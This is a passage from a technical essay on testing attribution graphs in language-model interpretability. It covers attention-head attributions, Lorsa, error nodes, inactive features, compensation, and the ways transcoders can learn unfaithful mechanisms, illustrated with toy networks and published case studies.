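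a_s · a_t · (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h

where O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix and attention_h is its attention weight between the two positions. They call this contribution the head loading. The price of using autoencoders is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method finds two stages. First, one group of heads copies "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, where it activates features for "the last token was Aunt". These heads attend to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature in the query matches a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

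To test the second stage, the team chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of those heads only, so the features remained available to the rest of the model. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence because the intervention changed only the scores the hypothesis is about.

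For the multiple-choice question, the important heads generally attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening those features on the key side of option B and strengthening them on option A or C.

QK attributions can also refute a hypothesis that an ordinary graph leaves open. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The team expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, the features for the verdict received strong input from fairly generic features on "banana", which couldn't explain the opposite answers. The difference was in which attention heads attended to "banana". "Concordance heads" attend to it when the stated colour fits, and "discordance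 heads" when it doesn't.

The team then weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, making both changes only on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No".

One practical difficulty is that many attention heads can contribute to a single edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces this number by training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights become zero. Over ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model. In one case, five heads were enough, compared with more than forty before. But such a graph describes the retrained model, so it can't show why a prediction about the original GPT-2 failed.

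### A sparse replacement for attention

Even a correct list of heads may not divide the computation into meaningful parts, because a single head can do several unrelated jobs and several heads can share one job. Researchers call this attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, deals with this by replacing the attention layer with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa).

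Lorsa is roughly a transcoder for attention. It learns to predict an attention layer's output from its input, using thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads per layer replace the original 12, and only 64 are active on each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the original 32, and 128 are active. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to computation that the original model spreads across several heads.

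He et al. first checked whether people might be able to understand these heads. They had a language model explain samples of Lorsa heads and autoencoder features from Pythia-160M, and scored the explanations automatically. Lorsa did better in six of the 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, worse in three, and about equally well in 15.

They also searched for heads that matter on particular tasks by ablating one Lorsa head at a time and letting the effect travel only through the MLPs and the residual stream. They found versions of known types, including induction heads. On "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads bring the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and the third to final digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

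These results show that Lorsa heads are about as easy to label as autoencoder features and that some of them matter for a task. They don't establish that a Lorsa head attends for the same reason as the underlying model, since Lorsa learns its own query and key weights. A graph with Lorsa heads gives the researcher a hypothesis about attention, which an ordinary graph doesn't, but the researcher still has to test it on the original heads. Lin and colleagues announced Qwen3-1.7B graphs that combine Lorsa with transcoders, but their announcement reports no interventions.

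### Error nodes carry the influence

Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully explain how Haiku recognized 1945 as the correct answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. Unusual text makes this problem worse. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and random capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training. The problem also occurs with other prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

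The overall replacement score gives a first indication of how much the graph explains, but the share of the target's own input that comes from error nodes is more useful. If error nodes supplied 2.5 of C's 3.5 units, a prediction about the remaining 1.0 might hold, but the graph would still leave most of C's activation unexplained.

Error nodes can also make a prediction fail when their share seems too small to matter. The local replacement model holds each error constant, but in the running model the error depends on the MLP's input, like the rest of the MLP's output. Suppressing A may therefore change an error that is fixed in the graph. The researcher can detect this by recalculating the errors in the second run.

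A researcher can test whether an error node matters to the answer by subtracting its vector from the MLP output at the node's layer and position. If the refusal disappears, the computation missing from the graph was important. If the model still refuses, the error may matter less than the graph indicates, or other parts of the model may also support the refusal.

The remedies are limited. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts. The best one improved the replacement score by only 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over a per-layer design with the same number of active features. Training the transcoder on more text like the prompt could help more in cases like the scrambled request.

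A researcher can also draw a graph for the request in normal spelling and check whether its features are active on the scrambled version. If they are, the graph provides a hypothesis to test on that version. If not, the scrambled prompt counts as one for which the graph makes no prediction.

### A silent feature matters

A graph shows only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature staying off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and its "known entity" features suppress them when a question is about a familiar person or thing. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. A researcher who removed the "known entity" features might predict a different sport and get a refusal instead.

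Suppose, with invented numbers, a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0.5 and gets +2.0 from features for questions and −3.0 from features for known entities. Its preactivation is −1.0, so it stays off. Removing the known-entity features raises the preactivation to 2.0, and the feature turns on. The graph's arithmetic can predict this only if the researcher includes the inactive feature as a target.

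Typically, the intervention produces an output to which the graph has no path, and it activates features that were inactive before. To find such features in advance, Ameisen and colleagues used contrastive pairs, which are prompts that differ in the property of interest. They compared questions about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with questions about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. A feature that is active for Batkin but not for Jordan may be one that the model suppresses when it can answer the question.

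One pair isn't enough, because "Batkin" is also a rarer word than "Jordan". Several pairs with both common and rare invented names would show which features respond to unfamiliarity rather than to word rarity. The decisive test is to remove the known-entity features again while holding "can't answer" at zero. If the model then answers instead of refusing, the inactive feature explains the refusal.

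To build contrastive pairs, a researcher needs some idea of what the model might be suppressing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more open search, in which the researcher ablates features one at a time and records which inactive features each ablation switches on. Before starting this search, the researcher should check that the feature missing from the graph was inactive, since pruning also removes active features. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, calculated edges for at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

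### Other components compensate

When Kamath and colleagues stopped some heads from attending to "Sally", they suspected that heads in later layers had begun attending there instead, which they call the "hydra head" effect. Once they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they had to steer fewer than half as many heads to produce the same change in the answer.

An answer can survive an intervention because another component compensates by contributing more than it did before, or because a parallel path contributes the same amount in both runs and that amount is sufficient. Comparing the component's activation in the two runs distinguishes these explanations. Holding the component at its normal activation during the intervention should restore the predicted effect only if it was compensating.

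Parallel paths are harder to find if the graph omits one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes two paths joined like an OR gate, so that either is enough to produce the output. A search for the smallest adequate circuit then keeps one path and discards the other. Intervening on combinations of features would reveal both, but 20 features have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. A feasible compromise is to test only combinations of features that have edges to the same target.

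It isn't clear how often compensation spoils a prediction. In the ablation results that Ameisen and colleagues plot for three prompts, few pairs of features have a high influence but almost no effect. This suggests that complete compensation is uncommon, although some could have occurred in the layers the experiments held fixed.

### The label is wrong or too coarse

Edge weights don't depend on labels, so if B and C change by the predicted amounts but the output isn't what their labels suggest, the labels are probably wrong.

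To complete a rhyme with "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know whether the model works this way or the transcoder has split one feature into several. If a researcher labelled the whole group "rhymes with bent" and amplified it, the model might produce a word ending in "-es". That result would count against the label, but the graph's edges could still be right.

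A label can also fail because a more specific feature fires instead in some of the cases it covers. Ameisen and colleagues mention that a model might have a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The prediction that a "U.S. cities" feature will fire on "New York" would then fail even though the model represents New York as a city. Checking which neighbouring features fire on the same sentence would reveal the specific one. The researcher can then correct the label or the group, but has to test the new version on inputs that weren't used to make the correction.

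### B falls and C does not

Suppose removing A lowers B from 4.0 to 1.0, as predicted, but lowers C from 3.5 to 3.4 instead of the predicted 2.0. The logit for "an" falls by 0.04 instead of 0.6. The intervention holds layers 10 to 19, with attention patterns and normalization frozen.

The prediction was numerical, so a wrong label can't explain why C didn't fall. Attention can't have counteracted the effect either, because the patterns were fixed. A second run with the patterns free to change would show whether A also acts through attention.

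The frozen setup allows an exact accounting of the remaining causes. The change in C is the sum of the changes in its inputs, which come from the features and the errors of earlier layers. B fell by 3.0 and has a weight of 0.5 onto C, so its share is −1.5. Some other contribution must have added 1.4. The table gives the predicted pattern and three simplified patterns of failure:

| Contribution to the change in C | Predicted | Layer 20 held by mistake | Layer 20 doesn't respond as the transcoder does | Later features compensate |
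|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Error at layer 20 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.4 | 0 |
| Features in layers 21 to 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.4 |
| Total | −1.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the code held layer 20 constant by mistake, the MLP's output there is identical in both runs. In that case the experiment itself failed, and it needs to be rerun with the correct range.

If the MLP was free to respond but hardly did, the graph may be wrong about B. Removing A completely may have put the model in a state that the transcoder reconstructs badly, so a smaller change is worth trying. A steering factor of 0.9 lowers B by 0.3 and should lower C by 0.15. If the MLP doesn't respond to this change either, the transcoder has probably learned a different mechanism from the MLP, in which case no choice of strength or range will make the prediction hold.

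In the last column, layer 20 responded as predicted and later features cancelled the effect. Suppose nearly all the compensation comes from one feature, E, in layer 24, which was inactive in the first run. The researcher can then predict that removing A while holding E at zero will lower C to about 2.0 and the logit by about 0.6. This prediction could still fail, since other features may compensate in place of E or the MLP in layer 30 may not pass the change on. If the prediction succeeds, the chain exists, but the model doesn't depend on it for this prompt.

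### When a rescue makes the claim untestable

Any failure could in principle result from compensation, a hidden error or an unlucky layer range. A researcher who accepts these explanations without testing them can defend any graph. If the researcher qualifies the claim "removing A lowers the logit for 'an'" first with "unless E compensates" and then with "unless E or some other feature compensates", no measurement of the logit could count against it.

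The proposal about E is acceptable because it names a feature and a measurement, and the result could prove it wrong. Even if it passes, the original prediction stays recorded as a failure. The researcher should test the revised claim on new prompts and decide beforehand how many revisions to allow. If the last revision also fails, the reasonable conclusion is that the evidence doesn't support the edge.

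Researchers have to apply the same checks to successes. Suppose a prediction passes on 18 of 30 prompts, or 60%. The researcher examines the 12 failures and excludes six because error nodes dominate C's input. The success rate rises to 18 of 24, or 75%. But if error nodes also dominate on eight of the prompts that passed, excluding those too leaves 10 successes out of 16, or about 63%. Nearly all of the improvement came from examining only the failures. The results should also report how many prompts were excluded, here 14, because the graph couldn't make a prediction worth testing on them.

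## Why a confirmed prediction can still misdescribe the mechanism

Two programs can sort a list with different algorithms and always return the same result, so comparing their outputs can't show which algorithm each one uses. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses this analogy for transcoders. If a transcoder computes an MLP's output differently from the MLP itself, an attribution graph built from it can pass many tests and still describe the wrong steps.

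In the graph of the A-B-C chain, A excites B and B excites C. Suppose that in the underlying model A excites B but raises C through a different MLP, and B has no effect on C. With suitable invented weights, both mechanisms give the same numbers when the researcher removes A:

| Intervention | C if A acts through B | C if A acts through a different MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Remove A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
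| Remove A, but add back what B lost | 3.5 | 2.0 |

B falls from 4.0 to 1.0 under both mechanisms. A researcher who predicted the fall in B, C and the logit would be right about every direction and size, whichever mechanism the model uses. The mechanisms differ only in the last row, which requires a second intervention that wasn't part of the original prediction.

### How far the two models agree

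Ameisen and colleagues measured the mechanistic faithfulness of the local replacement model as a whole, instead of checking one path at a time. They made the same change to the local replacement model and the underlying model at a single token position, with attention patterns frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of an unmodified run to isolate the effect of the change, then compared the effects in the two models.

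They tried three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction, and altering a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the third kind the closest to what happens in normal runs. A random direction may have little effect on the model, and the replacement model is most sensitive to the encoder vectors.

One layer after the change, the effects had the cosine similarity of about 0.8 mentioned earlier, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. To see what these figures mean, take the error as the squared distance between the two effects, divided by the squared length of the real one. If the predicted effect is r times as long as the real effect and their cosine similarity is c, then

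error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.4. The two reported figures are therefore consistent with a prediction that is about the right size but points roughly 37 degrees away from the real effect. If c stays at 0.8 but the predicted effect is twice as long as the real one, the error rises to 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no effect.

The discrepancies seem to compound over longer distances. Ameisen and colleagues describe a gradual loss of accuracy in the direction of the effects but a potentially "catastrophic" one in their size. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but they had worse errors in size and showed signs of slightly less accurate directions. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

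These results seem to conflict with the many case studies in which interventions had the predicted effects. In their discussion of limitations, Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to how coarsely the case studies test the graphs. Researchers usually change a whole supernode, check only the direction of the effects, and report the layer range with the largest effect. A graph makes much finer predictions, about any single feature's effect on any other at any layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers after a change but much less well many layers later, and they conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

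The influence-ablation correlation of 0.72 doesn't conflict with this, since a ranking can be accurate even when the predicted effect sizes are far off. A stricter test would choose one feature and one layer range in advance, then predict the size of an effect ten layers later. The layer-by-layer comparison suggests that most graphs would fail this test.

### A feature that memorizes one input

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original network doesn't have. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons for each number:

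y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

The network handles every number separately. In the transcoder's training data, most numbers are zero and the rest lie between −1 and 1. With data like this, the transcoder easily learns the network's own solution, with one feature for each neuron.

Olah then made one particular input p appear repeatedly in the data. It has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the inputs, the transcoder learned a "datapoint feature", which detects p as a whole and writes p as its output:

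contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Sparsity training favors the datapoint feature because it handles p with one active feature instead of the three that the ordinary solution needs. Datapoint features can form only if the training data repeats an input and the training penalizes feature activity. In Olah's experiments, the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty determined whether they formed.

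The datapoint feature reduces total activity only if the three ordinary features are also inactive on p, and Olah found that the transcoder had rotated them so that they were. In a simplified version with invented numbers and only non-negative inputs, the datapoint feature has λ = 2 and b = 5, so it fires when the first three numbers add up to more than 2.5. The ordinary feature for the first number becomes ReLU(x_1 − 0.6x_2 − 0.6x_3), and the other two change in the same way.

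| First three inputs | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 |

The transcoder is exactly right on p and on the common inputs with a single nonzero number. An attribution graph for p would contain one node for the whole pattern, with edges from all three inputs. Removing the three inputs together would confirm the graph, because it correctly predicts that the output falls to zero. Removing only the first input would refute it, because the graph predicts a large drop in the second and third outputs, but they don't change in the network. A test that only changes whole supernodes can miss this kind of error.

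In a language model, the counterpart of p might be a standard licence or another text that occurs many times in the transcoder's training data. A datapoint feature may be accurate there, because the model may have memorized the text too. The researcher can test this by changing one word at a time. The model's later activations should change roughly as the feature predicts if the model has memorized the text as a unit, but most of those activations should stay the same if it processes the words separately.

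### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. At p, the network's Jacobian for the first three numbers has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In the numerical example, the transcoder's Jacobian is 2 in all nine places:

| | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
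| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

The two have identical outputs at p, but their slopes differ, so they compute those outputs differently. Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural way to compare mechanisms in a single layer. The weights are a poor basis for comparison because reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what a ReLU layer computes. Neither operation affects the Jacobian.

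"Jacobian matching" adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables to the transcoder's training:

penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the full tables for a large model would take an enormous amount of compute. The average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² over suitable random vectors v equals the quantity the full tables would give, and backpropagation can compute it with little compute.

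In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated. A transcoder could also exploit the penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which change the slopes while barely being active. In a real model, matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian contains one strong direction for the concept and nine weak ones for the rest, and a transcoder doesn't need to reproduce the weak ones.

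Olah presents this as a preliminary note that deserves low confidence. The note gives a good reason to try Jacobian matching on language models, but no evidence that doing so makes their attribution graphs more faithful.

### Two steps redrawn as one

A single-layer transcoder can diverge from the model only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the correct vector after one nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this restriction because a feature in an early layer can directly write the results of later layers.

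In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to amplify information repeatedly to keep it from being drowned out. Part of the appeal of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is that they can represent this repeated amplification with features in one layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from a per-layer transcoder had a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the CLT replaced with features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also had "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the interaction also occurs in the model.

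*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates a clearer case in a network whose mechanism the researchers wrote by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

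e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. Each value has its own direction in the residual stream, so what the network represents is unambiguous.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoder learned the two steps. The CLT also reconstructed every output perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Its eight working features, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final one.

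The training objective favours this shortcut because it usually penalises a second decoder vector less than a second feature. The usual penalty depends on the length of all a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Two vectors of length 1 joined together have a length of √2, or about 1.4, whereas two separate features with one such vector each would count as 2. For ten layers, the figures are about 3.2 and 10. A Top-K transcoder does not penalise extra decoder vectors at all.

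An intervention can expose the shortcut, but only with the right layer range. When a and c are true and b and d are false, e, g and i are all 1, and a single CLT feature writes all three values. If a researcher removes that feature with constrained patching over both layers, the patch itself sets i to 0, so the graph appears to pass. If the range ends after the first layer, the patch removes only e and g. The graph then predicts that i will stay at 1, because the feature writes i directly, but the real second layer computes ReLU(0 − 1) and returns 0.

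### Evidence from language models

The study with the Boolean example compared CLTs and per-layer transcoders in GPT-2, using 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of a CLT's direct contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth.

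Both results fit the idea that CLTs push computation into early features, but they don't prove it. A CLT that correctly merged long chains of amplification would also shift activity towards early layers.

The two transcoders also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell", as in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph combines features for forms of the word "sell" with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph runs mostly from individual words in the first two layers to the output, as if the model had memorized the text.

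The verb-list features behave like a real part of the model. They fired at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and didn't fire on any of 20 control prompts. Reversing them at a moderate strength changed "sell" to "selling" and produced similar changes in an invented licence that the model can't have memorized. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the CLT could be right about the licence.

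A researcher could test this with the kind of intervention that exposed the Boolean shortcut, suppressing the early CLT features only in their own layers and leaving the later MLPs free to respond. If restoring the verb-list features to their normal values then removes the effect on "sell", part of the computation runs through a step that the CLT graph omits. The test needs a control, because restoring any strong feature that promotes "sell" would also reduce the effect.

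### Would unfamiliar inputs settle it?

In an online discussion of the Boolean example, one reader proposed the simpler test of giving the network inputs other than +1 and −1 and checking whether the CLT still predicts the outputs. On this view, a transcoder's unfaithfulness matters because it will lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Lange, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the test would be useful but not that it defines faithfulness. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly through different mechanisms, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader replied that such a difference would not interest them if it never led to a wrong prediction about behaviour.

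The Boolean network itself supports Lange's point. One can write a single-step formula for i, with one term for each of the four combinations of signs:

i = sum of ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

For a − b = 1.5 and c − d = 2, the two-step network gives 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, and the formula gives 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 0.5. The two agree on every input between −1 and 1, including fractions, but can differ outside that range. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network returns 1 and the formula returns 0.

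A transcoder that used this formula would pass the reader's test on any fractional input in the normal range but still have the wrong number of steps. The trained CLT might well fail, since it learned from only 16 inputs. Failure on unfamiliar inputs therefore proves that the mechanisms differ, but success doesn't prove that they are the same. Removing e and g while leaving a, b, c and d alone shows whether they are the same, even on familiar inputs.

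Lange's distinction also matters for behaviour when people intervene on the network. Removing its intermediate results would stop it from answering "true", although the CLT graph implies that this can't work.

Other readers asked whether a circuit's depth matters if a single layer can do the same job, and whether the licence example merely shows that the CLT missed one feature. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that the training objective makes a CLT likely to miss middle-layer features. The theory behind the second claim is convincing, but there is still little evidence for it from language models.

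### Lookup tables and a helix

Features can also each be correct and still hide the structure they form together. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because their training preserves information about the model's activations but not their geometric arrangement.

Ameisen and colleagues use the example of addition, where the attribution graphs contain lookup-table features such as "_6 + _9". Kantamneni and Tegmark instead found evidence that language models represent numbers as a helix. As a number grows, its representation moves along a line and around several circles. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the evidence includes low-dimensional subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those subspaces preserves much of the model's ability to add.

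On the circle for last digits, consecutive numbers are 36 degrees apart. The number 36 ends in 6, so it sits at 6 × 36 = 216 degrees, and 59 ends in 9, so it sits at 9 × 36 = 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or the digit 5. A model could therefore add last digits by rotating, without storing a separate entry for each pair of digits.

The two accounts may overlap. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method, and some of the features activate in patterns similar to those of the neurons in the helix study. Other features, such as those for sums that start with 9 or 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that some of their less important periodic features are artifacts of the circular representation.

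Olah distinguishes a transcoder that captures the wrong mechanism from one that captures the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated form, such as hundreds of discrete features spaced around a circle. The complicated form is a nuisance, but it doesn't make the graph false. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" feature can't show which case applies, because suppressing a feature that covers one segment of the circle would have the same effect as suppressing a real entry in a lookup table.

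A more informative experiment would rotate only the last-digit component of one number by 36 degrees, leaving its other components, including the odd-even one, unchanged. If the model handles each circle separately, the last-digit component of the sum should also rotate by 36 degrees while its odd-even component stays the same. A lookup feature writes a fixed vector, so both components should change together when one entry replaces another. The model could also use a mixture of the two mechanisms, and detecting that would require testing many pairs of numbers.

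### Small circuits that do the task differently

Another way to get a readable circuit is to train a model in which most weights are zero and then prune everything not needed for a narrow task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists this method, from Gao and colleagues (2025), among the alternatives to transcoders. Because the remaining parts come from the model itself, one might expect the circuit to be faithful.

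A replication on small models confirmed that weight-sparse models tend to have smaller circuits than ordinary models and that these circuits look interpretable. But it also tested a nonsense task in which the correct word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The model had no reason to have a mechanism for this, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the task with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. The pruning algorithm can therefore build a circuit by removing parts whose contributions happen to cancel in the right way.

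Pruned circuits for real tasks also differed from the original model. In one, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. The circuit still got the right answer because it kept only components that respond to names. Some nodes also changed roles, such as one that recognized questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should match the gender of the first person named. The two names always had different genders during pruning, so a circuit could do equally well by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a good score, but many of those runs produced circuits that failed almost completely when the names had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those same-gender prompts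 right.

The two mechanisms are easy to tell apart here because they must give different answers for two names of the same gender. For other tasks, the rival mechanism may be harder to guess. One proposal from the discussion of these results is to remove random subsets of the parts outside the circuit instead of removing them all. A faithful circuit should keep working, but one that relies on effects that happen to cancel should fail on many subsets.

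These findings don't transfer directly to attribution graphs. The algorithm for weight-sparse models searches for the set of nodes that scores best on the task, whereas pruning an attribution graph only ranks nodes by influence. Attribution graphs should therefore be less prone to invented circuits, though this still needs testing.

### What the proposed remedies can rule out

Intervening on the underlying model is the main defence against an unfaithful transcoder, and it rules out many wrong graphs. A graph from a transcoder with random decoder vectors would hardly ever predict a switch from Austin to Sacramento. But a strong intervention can create the effect it is supposed to detect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that unnatural activations may "recruit hidden circuits", and notes that experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku multiplied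 some features by up to 15.

Suppose a "California" feature normally contributes 1 unit to the input of a neuron with a threshold of 5. The neuron is inactive on ordinary prompts about California. At ten times its normal strength, the feature contributes 10 units, the neuron fires, and the model answers "Sacramento" by a route it doesn't normally use. A researcher can check for this by running the ordinary prompt about Oakland and seeing whether every component that carries the effect in the modified run is also active there.

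Per-layer transcoders remove the shortcut found in the Boolean network because their features can't write to later layers, so comparing a per-layer graph with a CLT graph for the same prompt is a useful check. But when the two graphs disagree, the per-layer graph isn't necessarily the more accurate one. Olah's datapoint feature appeared in an ordinary single-layer transcoder. In the layer-by-layer comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of effects about as well as CLTs did. The per-layer transcoders' errors were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster in the largest versions.

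Training could penalize each of a cross-layer transcoder's decoder vectors separately, so that one feature writing to ten layers would incur as large a penalty as ten features writing to one layer each. The Boolean researchers considered this the most promising fix but hadn't tested it. Someone who tried a version of it on Qwen-3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers.

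Graphs built from the model's own neurons don't need a transcoder. The usual objection to them is that too many neurons take part in any computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) challenges this objection. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output vector, but this study used the neurons' activations before the MLP's final matrix and found circuits about 100 times smaller. On a task where Llama 3.1 8B has to make a verb agree with its subject, about 200 neurons recovered nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

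Intervening on the model's own neurons changes actual components of the model and involves no reconstruction error. In a test on 50 questions about state capitals, varying a single neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value could, in most cases, switch the answer from the capital to the name of the state. This is a much smaller intervention than reversing a whole supernode at several times its strength.

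But the edges between neurons are still approximate, because the method calculates them with the attention patterns, the normalization and part of each neuron's nonlinearity frozen. An edge can therefore mispredict the effect of a large change, just as it can in a graph of transcoder features. The graph for the Dallas question contained 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and arranged them in six groups. Steering changed the top answer for five groups, but not for the one labelled "state".

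The study's "faithfulness" score is the share of the model's preference between two answers that remains when all neurons outside the circuit are set to their average values. This also differs from mechanistic faithfulness, and the pruned weight-sparse circuits scored well on a similar measure. But this study chose neurons by their estimated contribution instead of searching for the best-scoring set, which probably makes invented circuits less likely. A researcher could test the steps themselves by applying the Dallas experiment proposed earlier to these neurons, suppressing the "Dallas" group while holding the "Texas" group at its normal activations.
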